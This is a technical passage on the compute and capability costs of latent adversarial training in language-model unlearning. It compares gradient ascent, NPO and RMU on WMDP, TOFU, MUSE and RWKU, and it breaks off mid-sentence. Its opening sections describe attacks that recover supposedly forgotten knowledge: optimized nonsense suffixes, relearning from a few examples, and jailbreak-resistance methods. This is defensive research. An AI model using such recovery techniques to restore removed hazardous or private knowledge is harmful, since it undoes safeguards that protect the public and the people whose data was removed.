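# What adversarial training costs in language model unlearning: compute and retained ability

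## How an adversary is added to unlearning, and what counts as a cost

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. In large language models, that knowledge may be private information, copyrighted text, or technical material that would help someone build a weapon. Part of the motive is legal, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to be forgotten. Training a new model from scratch without the texts in question would fully honour such a request, but almost nobody can afford to do this for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers approximate it by fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing to train the existing model on a small dataset built for the purpose.

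The approximation tends to be shallow. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, describe a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling that no longer names the author of Harry Potter but still answers correctly when asked who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley. They then automated the search for such failures by optimising nonsense strings to append to questions, and recovered the supposedly unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of cases. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned unlearned models on two examples of the forgotten material and on average recovered more than half of the lost performance, an effect called relearning. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed three families of gradient-based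 methods and still found none that matches a model retrained without the unwanted data.

One way to add an adversary to unlearning is to search, at each training step, for a small change to the model's internal activations that brings the unwanted knowledge back. The training then suppresses the knowledge with that change in place. This search, called the inner adversary, takes extra compute, and the stronger forgetting it causes can also reduce useful abilities.

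### The objective and three base methods

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses, one for forgetting and one for keeping:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a piece of text, and $y$ is its continuation. The forget set $D_f$ holds texts containing the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set $D_r$ holds texts used to preserve everything else. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss $\ell_r$ counts. For this loss, researchers mostly use next-token cross-entropy (the loss of normal language-model training) or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises departures from the original model's predictions on the retain texts.

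Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, raised $\lambda$, the weight of the retain loss, from 0 to 5 in steps. General performance improved throughout. To their surprise, forgetting also improved up to a weight of about 2, and then got worse. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while the forget loss removes the facts from it.

Base methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$. The oldest is gradient ascent, which takes the normal training loss and flips its sign:

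$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Minimising this loss makes the forget text ever less probable. The loss has no lower bound, because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score is $1-p$, which approaches 1 as the token gets less likely, so the weights keep changing long after the model has forgotten the text. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which general performance drops quickly to zero and the model writes gibberish. Practitioners can stop training early, but the right moment varies from task to task, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in it.

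Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It compares the current model's probability for the forget text with the probability under the original model, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. At the start $r=1$ and the weight is 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. The weight then shrinks as the model forgets. With $\beta=1$, it is about 0.18 for a text that has become ten times less likely and about 0.02 for one that has become a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues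 prove that the parameters drift from their starting point linearly with training time under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between a model's layers. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its full loss, both terms included, as

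$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $\theta_0$ the original weights, $u$ a random direction drawn once before training, $c$ its length and $\alpha$ the retain weight. On forget texts the training drives the activation towards a meaningless vector; on retain texts it holds the activation where it was. For Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, the usual values are $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$. Dang and colleagues show that the steering lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which is why it answers wrongly or nonsensically. They also found that the forget term stops converging when the activations are already longer than $c$, as happens in the middle and later layers, so plain RMU works best early in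 the network.

The word "perturbation" can mislead here. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as a method that applies controlled perturbations to activations, but RMU permanently changes the weights, which then produce different activations on their own. An inner adversary adds a vector directly to the activations for one training step, after which the vector is removed.

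### Adding the adversary

To write the adversary down, cut the model in two at some layer. Let $f_\theta$ be the part that turns text into activations at that layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into predictions. A latent perturbation $\delta$ is a vector added at the cut, so that the second part receives $f_\theta(x)+\delta$. Both Sheshadri's and Yuan's teams add it to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer of a transformer contributes. The training problem becomes

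$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\ell_f\big(y\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

$$\text{with}\quad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log p\big(y\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)$$

The lower line is the adversary. Among all perturbations no longer than $\epsilon$, it picks the one that makes the forbidden text most likely. The upper line then adjusts the weights so that the text becomes unlikely even so. When the forget loss is gradient ascent, both lines concern the same quantity, $\log p$, with one side raising it and the other lowering it, hence the name min-max objective. (Yuan and colleagues state the problem in terms of the prediction loss, so in their version the weights maximise and the perturbation minimises. They also write $\kappa$ for the budget.)

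The method depends on the size of the limit $\epsilon$, called the norm budget. A long enough vector could overwrite the activations and force almost any output from any model, even one that had never seen the forget set, so training against it would mostly damage the model. With a tiny budget, the adversary can't recover anything, and the method is roughly the same as its base form.

Real attackers type prompts, but researchers perturb activations instead, partly for convenience. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so searching through them is slow, whereas a perturbation to the activations is a vector of real numbers that can be optimized with gradients. Yuan and colleagues also argue that every adversarial prompt shifts the activations, so a model that withstands such shifts should withstand prompts. But many shifts within the size limit used in training may not correspond to any prompt,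 so the model may lose ability by learning to resist attacks that cannot occur. Sheshadri and colleagues prefer activations because they expect models to represent concepts more abstractly there than in the input. Training at that level might therefore remove the knowledge more thoroughly, though they say their results do not yet confirm this.

The min-max description fits gradient ascent and NPO better than RMU. In gradient ascent and NPO, the adversary and the weight update push the same probability in opposite directions. When Sheshadri and colleagues add an adversary to RMU, it still lowers the prediction loss on the forget text, but the weight update minimises the distance between the perturbed activation, $h_\theta(x)+\delta$, and the random target, $c\,u$. The model is still trained under attack, but the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity.

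Their "gradient ascent" minimises $-\log(1-p)$ on the forget text instead of $\log p$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p$, so it shrinks toward zero as the text becomes improbable. This makes the method more like NPO than the runaway loss above, so their gradient-ascent figures and Yuan's come from different base methods.

### One training step

In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues perturb layer 4 of Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and take six attack steps ($K=6$). With those settings and Sheshadri and colleagues' treatment of the retain texts, a single training step runs as follows.

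1. Draw a batch of forget texts and compute the activations at layer 4. Set $\delta$ to a small random vector.
2. Freeze the weights. Add $\delta$, run the remaining layers, measure the prediction loss on the forget texts and send the gradient back as far as $\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If it is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$ without turning it.
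4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until six updates are done.
5. Freeze $\delta$ and release the weights. Compute the forget loss with $\delta$ still added, compute the retain loss on a retain batch with no perturbation, and update the weights on the weighted sum.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent, a standard tool of adversarial training. In symbols, with step size $\eta$,

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big),\qquad \Pi_\epsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right)$$

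If an update leaves $\delta$ with length 8 and the budget is 5, the projection multiplies every component by 5/8. The next batch starts with a new $\delta$, and the trained model runs without $\delta$.

Each attack step in this loop needs its own forward and backward pass, so compute grows with $K$. The forget loss is computed on the model under attack, while in Sheshadri and colleagues' loss functions the retain term is computed only on the model without the attack. No term in the objective rewards good behaviour on harmless text whose activations resemble those of perturbed forbidden text. This is most likely to harm performance on material close in topic to the forget set.

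### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

The adversary described so far is targeted. It has a specific output in view, the forbidden text $\tilde{y}$, and minimises the loss on it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

An untargeted adversary starts from the desired output $y$ and maximises the loss on that:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

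Suppose a model should answer "I don't know" when asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is. The targeted search looks for activations that make the model name him. The untargeted search looks for any activations that make "I don't know" less likely, so it may well find noise, or activations that make the model decline to answer in other words. In that case, the model trains against activations that have little to do with the knowledge it is supposed to lose.

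Earlier work on latent adversarial training in language models, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, used untargeted attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced targeted attacks for unlearning, and Yuan and colleagues' adversary is targeted in the same sense, though they do not use the word. Targeted attacks suit unlearning because gradient ascent, NPO and RMU specify what the model should stop producing but not a correct replacement, so an untargeted adversary has no natural answer to push the model away from. The only direct comparison of the costs of targeted and untargeted attacks in the Sheshadri and Yuan papers comes from a different task, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its refusals). On that task, the untargeted version did less harm to general performance but gave much weaker protection against some of the attacks.

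### What the benchmarks measure

Four benchmarks dominate the literature, and each pairs a test of removal with some test of what remains.

| Benchmark | Knowledge to remove | Test of removal | Test of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and computer security | Four-choice questions; guessing scores 25% | None built in; papers add MMLU, AGIEval or MT-Bench |
| TOFU | Biographies of invented authors | Similarity to a model retrained without them | "Model utility" on retained and real-world knowledge |
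| MUSE | News articles or books | Recited passages, factual questions, traces of training membership | Questions on the retain set |
| RWKU | Facts about real, well-known people | Fill-in-the-blank, direct and adversarial questions | Neighbour questions; reasoning, truthfulness, factuality, fluency |

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and later authors also credit the paper for RMU. The benchmark's questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that the questions themselves don't teach anyone to build a weapon. Li and colleagues also wrote a chemistry section, but they did not try to unlearn that knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The forget texts are biology papers and code-hosting pages, whereas the test is multiple-choice, so a falling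 score suggests that the removal generalises beyond the training format.

Unlike the others, TOFU lets researchers train the ideal comparison, a model that never saw the material to be forgotten, with little compute. Pratyush Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, who appear in no real text, with 20 question-answer pairs each. A model learns about all of them by fine-tuning, and then 1%, 5% or 10% are chosen for unlearning. Researchers compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the chosen authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

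RWKU gives the developer only the name of the person to forget, so the developer has to build the forget set from text the model generates about that person. MUSE supplies real texts and checks six properties. Yuan and colleagues use the four that concern forgetting, privacy and retained knowledge, and leave out the two that concern large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

There are three kinds of cost measure. One is general ability, meaning performance on broad tests unrelated to the forget set. The most common is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to college physics. AGIEval draws on exams written for people, such as university entrance tests. Both measure whether a model picks the right option, so its score can hold steady while its free-form writing gets worse.

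Neighbour knowledge is benign knowledge close in topic to the forget set, and losing it is called over-forgetting. RWKU tests for this directly. For example, a model that should forget J.K. Rowling should still know who Harry Potter's best friends are. The benchmark scores answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference. WMDP has no neighbour set, so Li and colleagues used individual MMLU subjects instead. After unlearning, scores held up in college biology but dropped sharply in virology. The overall MMLU score averages 57 subjects, so it changes little when scores in one or two fall sharply, and a steady average is weak evidence that a model kept its neighbour knowledge.

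Fluency is the hardest of the three to measure well. RWKU uses n-gram entropy. It counts the two-word and three-word sequences in the model's output and computes, for each length,

$$H=-\sum_{g} q(g)\,\log q(g)$$

where $q(g)$ is the share of sequence $g$ among all sequences of that length, and then takes a weighted average of the two results. Text that repeats one phrase forever scores near zero, which catches a common symptom of collapse. Word salad scores high, because random sequences hardly ever repeat, so entropy measures variety and says nothing about sense. Some researchers run a gibberish classifier instead, a separate model trained to tell coherent text from noise. Li and colleagues use MT-Bench, in which a strong language model grades answers in a two-turn conversation. That comes closest to what a user would notice, although a single grade mixes fluency with helpfulness and correctness.

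### The right baseline

An unlearned model is nearly always somewhat worse than the model it came from, adversary or no adversary. Write $A$ for the score on any test of remaining ability. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{base+adv}} = \big(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{base}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{base+adv}}\big)$$

The ability lost to the adversary is only $A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{base+adv}}$, the gap between the same base method without and with it. This gap is negative if the adversarial run keeps more ability than the plain one. Measuring from the original model would also count the damage that the base method does without an adversary, which varies widely. On Zephyr-7B, which starts at 58.5% on MMLU, the method Li and colleagues favoured ended at 57.0% and three rivals ended between 41.5% and 53.7%, all without an adversary. An adversary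 added to the worst of these would appear to lower the score by 17 points even if it had no effect. Compute is likewise best compared with the passes that the base method already needs.

The difference between the adversarial and plain runs isolates the adversary's effect only if both runs use the same retain set, retain weight and stopping rule. Adversarial runs also often include other additions. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, stabilize theirs by interleaving ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. If the plain run lacked that fine-tuning, the difference would combine the effects of the adversary and the fine-tuning, and would probably make the adversary look less damaging than it is.

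An adversary normally makes the model forget more, and forgetting more reduces ability under any method. Plain NPO, for example, also loses general performance if you train longer or lower the retain weight to make the model forget more. When two runs forget different amounts, the difference in their retained ability therefore reflects both the method and the amount forgotten. It is sounder to compare how much ability each method keeps at equal forgetting, or to plot both quantities for many settings and compare the frontiers of best trade-offs. Sheshadri and colleagues say the frontier is what they care about, but most published tables, including theirs, give one chosen setting per method, so the reader has to weigh the extra forgetting against the extra loss of ability by eye.

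Papers also differ in how they report changes in scores. Sheshadri and colleagues give scores as fractions and describe drops in percentage points, while Yuan and colleagues give scores as percentages and report relative changes. A fall from 80% to 72% would be 8 percentage points under the first convention and 10% under the second.

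## Counting the extra training compute

The compute an inner adversary uses depends almost entirely on the structure of the training step, so simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of it. Measurements are harder to find. The most prominent ones come from training models to resist jailbreaks, and they mostly compare the latent adversary with an alternative that uses far more compute.

### Passes per weight update

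Take as the unit one forward and one backward pass through the whole model on one batch, and call this a pass. A base method with a retain loss needs two passes per weight update, one on the forget batch and one on the retain batch. Each of the $K$ attack steps adds about one more pass on the forget batch. An update therefore costs $2+K$ passes, and the ratio to the base method is

$$\frac{2+K}{2}=1+\frac{K}{2}$$

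With six attack steps that is 8 passes instead of 2, or four times the base cost.

A careful implementation can do a little better. The weights stay frozen during the attack and the perturbation enters at layer $l$ of $L$, so the activations below layer $l$ are identical at every attack step. The program can compute them once, cache them, and rerun only the layers above the cut:

$$\text{passes per update} = 2+K\,\frac{L-l}{L}$$

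With Yuan and colleagues' settings ($K=6$, $l=4$), a 32-layer Llama model needs $2+6\times 28/32=7.25$ passes, about 3.6 times the base compute. Caching saves little here because layer 4 is near the bottom of the network. An adversary at layer 16 would need 5 passes, 2.5 times the base. If the adversary perturbs several layers at once, only the layers below the lowest of them can be cached. Sheshadri and colleagues do not describe caching, so the lower figure is what is achievable, not a saving they reported.

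Both formulas assume forget and retain batches of equal size. More generally, if a share $s$ of the base method's passes goes to forget texts, the uncached ratio is $1+Ks$. Sheshadri and colleagues' gradient-ascent runs also include batches of Alpaca instructions. If each update used one such batch, the base method would use three passes instead of two, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 3. The adversary would still add six passes, so a low ratio can reflect a base method that uses more compute.

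An attack step can also take less compute than an ordinary pass, which the unit doesn't reflect. In the backward pass, ordinary training computes gradients for both the activations and the weights at each layer, while an attack step needs only the activation gradients. If the base method trains all the weights, an attack step therefore takes about two thirds of the compute of an ordinary pass, and the cached total in the example falls from 7.25 to 5.5, or 2.75 times the base. Many researchers instead use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. The base passes then also skip most of the weight-gradient computation, so the ratio returns to about 3.6. Sheshadri and colleagues use LoRA for gradient ascent, with and without the adversary, but for RMU they train a few layers' weights directly.

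### Reference models and RMU

Some base methods also need forward-only runs of the original model, on the forget texts for NPO and on the retain texts for a Kullback–Leibler retain loss. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a standard estimate that training takes $6ND$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of text. The forward pass takes $2ND$ of these and the backward pass $4ND$, so a forward-only run takes about a third of the compute of a forward and backward pass.

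NPO with a Kullback–Leibler retain loss takes about 2.67 passes per update without an adversary. The attack steps need no reference model, because the adversary minimises the plain prediction loss. Adding six of them brings the total to 8.67 passes, which is 3.25 times the base, or about 3 times with caching. Developers can also avoid the reference run on the forget set by storing one number per forget text, since the original model never changes. This is harder for the retain loss, which needs a full probability distribution over the vocabulary at every token, or more than 100,000 numbers per token for Llama 3.

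RMU has the opposite problem, because it takes very little compute on its own. Its loss compares activations at one early layer, so a training pass can stop there. If RMU reads layer 7 of 32, a pass on the forget batch and another on the retain batch each take $7/32$ of a full pass, and a forward run of the original model up to layer 7 brings the total to about 0.51 of a full pass. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary minimises the next-token loss, which is computed at the model's output, so every attack step has to run up to layer 32 and back. They got the best results by perturbing the layer just before the one RMU reads, which here is layer 6. Six cached attack steps from layer 6 take $6\times 26/32\approx 4.9$ passes, which brings the total to more than ten times that of RMU alone.

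| Base method (per weight update) | Base passes | With six attack steps | Ratio | Ratio with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and a retain loss | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus a batch of benign instructions | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| NPO and a Kullback–Leibler retain loss | 2.67 | 8.67 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| RMU read at layer 7, adversary at layer 6 | 0.51 | 6.51 | 12.8 | 10.6 |

*Calculated for a 32-layer model, with the adversary at layer 4 except in the RMU row. Attack steps count as full passes.*

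With caching, the adversary adds about five passes per update to RMU, no more than it adds to gradient ascent. The ratio to plain RMU's compute is high because plain RMU needs so little. It could be even higher, because RMU trains only three layers and its backward pass can stop after those. The ratio is smaller in code that runs the whole model forward and ignores everything above layer 7, because plain RMU then uses more compute.

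### Where the published ratios come from

For their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues report compute relative to refusal training, which fine-tunes a chat model towards refusals and away from harmful answers. On Llama-2-7B-chat, their latent method used 9 times as much compute as refusal training, and R2D2 used 6,558 times as much. R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), an earlier method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, searches for adversarial text, while the latent method searches for adversarial activations.

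The figure of 9 covers two adversaries, one that perturbs the token embeddings at the model's input and one that perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The figure for refusal training with the embedding adversary alone is also 9. The two figures are the same because a single backward pass from the output gives the gradient for every perturbation. Perturbing five places therefore takes no more passes than perturbing one, although perturbing the embeddings rules out caching.

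In the simple formula, a ratio of 9 corresponds to 16 attack steps per update. This match is only approximate because refusal training processes both a refusal and a harmful answer for each prompt and adds a benign batch. The ratio of 9 does not apply directly to unlearning.

Sheshadri and colleagues took their way of counting from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), which counts forward and backward passes separately and per example, not per batch. The paper compares R2D2 with two methods it introduces, both of which perturb token embeddings. CAT mixes harmful requests with a large amount of harmless data, and CAPO builds on preference optimisation and needs no harmless data.

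| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward / backward passes to build one attack | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Forward and backward passes in all | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update, one A100 GPU | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

R2D2 uses most of its compute searching for adversarial text. Each round of the search uses one forward and one backward pass to propose token swaps, then tries 512 candidate strings with a forward pass each and keeps the best. Five rounds take 2,570 passes, compared with 20 for ten steps on a continuous perturbation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reports that weight updates made up less than 3% of all operations in its own R2D2 runs, which lasted four to seven training rounds depending on the compute budget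 for each model. By contrast, ordinary training passes make up a quarter of the total in an unlearning update with six latent attack steps.

The total for CAT shows how the count works. With $b_u$ harmless examples and $b_a$ harmful ones per batch, $K$ attack steps and $T$ updates, it is

$$2\,(b_u+2b_a+K\,b_a)\,T = 2\,(54+16+80)\times 780 = 234{,}000$$

The leading 2 counts forward and backward separately, and the term $2b_a$ covers the two answers to each harmful request. (A batch of 64 with seven harmless examples for each harmful one should hold 56 harmless examples, not 54. The correction would raise the total by just over 1%.)

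For unlearning, the relevant comparison is with the same training without an adversary, and deleting the attack term gives its compute. Ten attack steps multiply the number of passes by 2.1 in CAT, which attacks only 8 examples in each batch, and by 6 in CAPO, which attacks all of them. Xhonneux and colleagues write that ten steps raise training time by an order of magnitude, which is more than either factor. With equal forget and retain batches, $s=1/2$, so the formula $1+Ks$ also gives a factor of 6 for unlearning.

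By the same count, CAPO with a single attack step, as long as the norm budget allows, takes 1.5 times the compute of CAPO with none. On Gemma-2B, a small open model, the one-step version cut the success rate of a strong text attack by 62.5 percentage points and MMLU by 2.5 points. The ten-step version cut them by 52.5 and 1.4 points. These differences are small for an evaluation with only 40 harmful requests, and they concern refusals rather than unlearning. In unlearning, changing the number of attack steps $K$ also changes how much the model forgets, so using less compute is not necessarily better overall. Gating, which switches the adversary off for part of training, would also save passes.

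### From passes to hours

Sheshadri and colleagues say they ignore "batch and device parallelism", which makes a large difference. Their latent method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. R2D2's candidate strings are independent, so a GPU can process many of them in parallel. Latent attack steps have to run in sequence, because each starts from the perturbation the last one produced. R2D2's passes are also nearly all forward passes. If a backward pass counts double, R2D2's disadvantage for a single attack in the Xhonneux count falls from 128 times to about 86.

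Pass counts can understate how long text search takes. In Xhonneux and colleagues' timings, R2D2 took 490 times as long as CAT per weight update, although it needed only 276 times as many passes. CAPO and CAT both took 3.2 seconds per update, even though CAPO's pass count was five times higher. Batch layout, sequence length and code quality evidently change the time per pass by large factors.

For unlearning, the pass count should be a better guide to training time. The attack steps use the same forget batch as the training step, and both versions of the method run on the same hardware with the same code. The attack steps run one after another, so they cannot gain much from parallelism that the base method lacks. Adding adversarial training at $K=6$ should therefore make gradient ascent or NPO take roughly three to four times as long, though this is an estimate, not a measurement.

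Sheshadri and colleagues report only that each unlearning run took less than 12 hours on a single A100 or H100 GPU, and the same time limit covers every training run in the paper. Because the limit holds with and without the adversary, it reveals little about the overhead. The jailbreak runs allow a slightly tighter bound. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs for under 12 hours, so it used less than 96 GPU hours, and a method that needs 36 times less compute used less than about 2.7.

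Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) provide the missing base times, but not the adversarial ones, in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. They timed six established unlearning methods, none with an inner adversary, on 7-billion-parameter models using one H100 GPU.

| Base method | TOFU | MUSE news | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, no retain loss | 307 s | 183 s | 290 s |
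| Gradient ascent and a retain loss | 907 s | 2,518 s | 572 s |
| NPO, no retain loss | 856 s | 228 s | 355 s |
| NPO and a Kullback–Leibler retain loss | 983 s | 4,063 s | 2,570 s |
| RMU | 305 s | 1,076 s | 1,478 s |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model | 542 s | 1,878 s | 2,648 s |

Plain unlearning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes between about three minutes and a little over an hour. Multiplying these times by the calculated ratios gives roughly an hour for gradient ascent with a retain loss and an adversary on TOFU. The slowest case with an adversary, NPO with its retain loss on the news texts, would take about three and a half hours. The extra compute for a single run is therefore modest in absolute terms, whatever the ratio.

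These estimates assume that the adversarial run takes as many weight updates as the plain run, but the same timings show that this assumption is fragile. Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent doubles the passes per update, yet it roughly doubled the training time only on MUSE books. The time tripled on TOFU and rose almost 14-fold on MUSE news. Differences in the training schedule, which Di Gennaro and colleagues took from each method's published settings, probably explain most of the increase beyond doubling. RMU has shorter passes, but it took as long as gradient ascent on TOFU and almost six times as long on MUSE news. An adversary that slows forgetting could also increase the number of updates a run needs, and the per-update ratio would then underestimate the extra compute.

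Memory should grow much less than time. The perturbation is one vector per token, a few megabytes for a text of several hundred tokens, and each attack step can discard its intermediate values before the next begins. A reference model needs far more memory, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, but NPO or a Kullback–Leibler retain loss may need that model with or without an adversary. This estimate also comes from the structure of the method, as neither the Sheshadri comparison nor the Di Gennaro timings include a memory measurement for adversarial unlearning.

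### Tuning, checkpoints and failed runs

The total training compute includes every run used to find the published settings, and adversarial training adds more settings to tune, including the layer or layers to perturb, the norm budget, the number of attack steps and the step size. Even a small grid of three layers, three norm budgets and two step counts requires 18 runs. Each run uses 3.6 times the compute of a plain unlearning run, so the grid uses as much compute as about 65 plain runs.

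Sheshadri and colleagues say they swept the perturbation size in all their experiments and tried different choices of layers before settling on four evenly spaced ones as a rule of thumb. With RMU, they had to choose where to perturb, which layers to train and where to read the activation. They used Li and colleagues' choices for the last two to keep the search manageable. They found that latent adversarial training "can also be challenging to configure and tune", and that the dataset, layers and perturbation size all strongly influenced the result.

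At 3.2 seconds per update, one CAT run of 780 updates takes about 42 minutes. All of Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments together took at least 1,904 GPU hours, as much as about 2,700 such runs. Much of this surely went on testing, even though they evaluated robustness on only 40 requests because text attacks take so much compute. Testing adversarial unlearning properly also takes a lot of compute, because it means attacking the unlearned model, and Yuan and colleagues' automated search for adversarial strings is the same compute-heavy kind as R2D2's.

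Checkpoints require additional storage and compute. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which developers train for a fixed number of epochs, save several intermediate models, and then evaluate each one to choose the best balance of forgetting and retention. At two bytes per parameter, ten full checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes, and each needs a complete benchmark run. The timings above don't include saving or evaluating checkpoints. They also use each method's published number of epochs, even where Di Gennaro and colleagues needed more to reproduce the published result, so the true base compute is higher.

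Evaluating a checkpoint takes no longer after adversarial training, because the perturbation is used only during training. The adversary therefore increases a whole project's compute by a somewhat smaller percentage than it increases the compute for training runs. But it also adds a second influence that changes during training, which may make the best stopping point harder to guess in advance and so require more checkpoints.

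Di Gennaro and colleagues avoid the selection step with MASC, a method that decides during training when to stop. At regular points it checks a few forget texts and measures how far the original next token is ahead of the model's highest-scoring alternatives. Training ends when few enough tokens still have a clear lead. MASC took 88 seconds on TOFU, 139 on the news texts and 65 on the books. It trains only LoRA matrices, which may account for part of the speed. On the news texts, it kept much less knowledge of the retain set than the slow NPO run, scoring 23 against 44. The original model scored 55.

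Adversarial unlearning can't simply reuse the stopping rule. Di Gennaro and colleagues tracked the same measure during gradient ascent with a retain loss and during SimNPO. It stayed close to its starting value in both, so the rule would not have stopped either method early. An adversarial version of either method would probably need its own rule, and checking the model without the perturbation might stop training before the model could resist the attack.

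Some runs produce nothing usable. Besides interleaving ordinary fine-tuning, Sheshadri and colleagues had to handle NaNs, the "not a number" values that appear when a calculation overflows. A single NaN in the gradient can spread to all the weights in one update and ruin the run. They also tried combining R2D2 with the latent adversary, but found the training unstable and left it for future work. Since an R2D2 run occupies eight GPUs, each failure wastes far more compute than a failed unlearning run on one GPU.

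## Weapons-related and Harry Potter unlearning with and without the adversary

An inner adversary adds training time and may also reduce a model's useful ability. Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) compared runs with and without the adversary, using two base methods to unlearn weapons-related knowledge and one to unlearn the Harry Potter books.

### The weapons experiment

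For the weapons experiment they used an off-the-shelf Zephyr-7B. The forget set was the biology and computer-security documents that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP, and the retain set was WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They ran gradient ascent and RMU, each with and without the adversary, using three random seeds per version. The gradient-ascent runs used LoRA matrices of rank 64. In the RMU runs they followed Li and colleagues and trained the full weights of the feed-forward blocks in three layers: the layer whose activations RMU uses and the two below it.

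They measured remaining ability with MMLU and AGIEval and removal with the WMDP questions, using 1,000 samples for each evaluation. The table separates the loss of ability that the base method causes alone from the loss that the adversary adds.

| Base method | Test | Original | Without adversary | With adversary | Lost to the base method | Lost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | MMLU | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 ± 0.45 |
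| RMU | AGIEval | 39.5 | 35.8 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 ± 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | MMLU | 59.9 | 48.0 | 56.6 | 11.9 | −8.6 ± 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent | AGIEval | 39.5 | 30.2 | 32.1 | 9.3 | −1.9 ± 6.0 |

*Percentage scores on Zephyr-7B, means of three runs. A negative loss means that the adversarial runs kept more ability. The last column gives the difference and its standard error, calculated from the published standard errors.*

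With RMU, the adversary lowered both scores. The published standard errors for MMLU are 0.2 points without the adversary and 0.4 with it, so the standard error of the difference is

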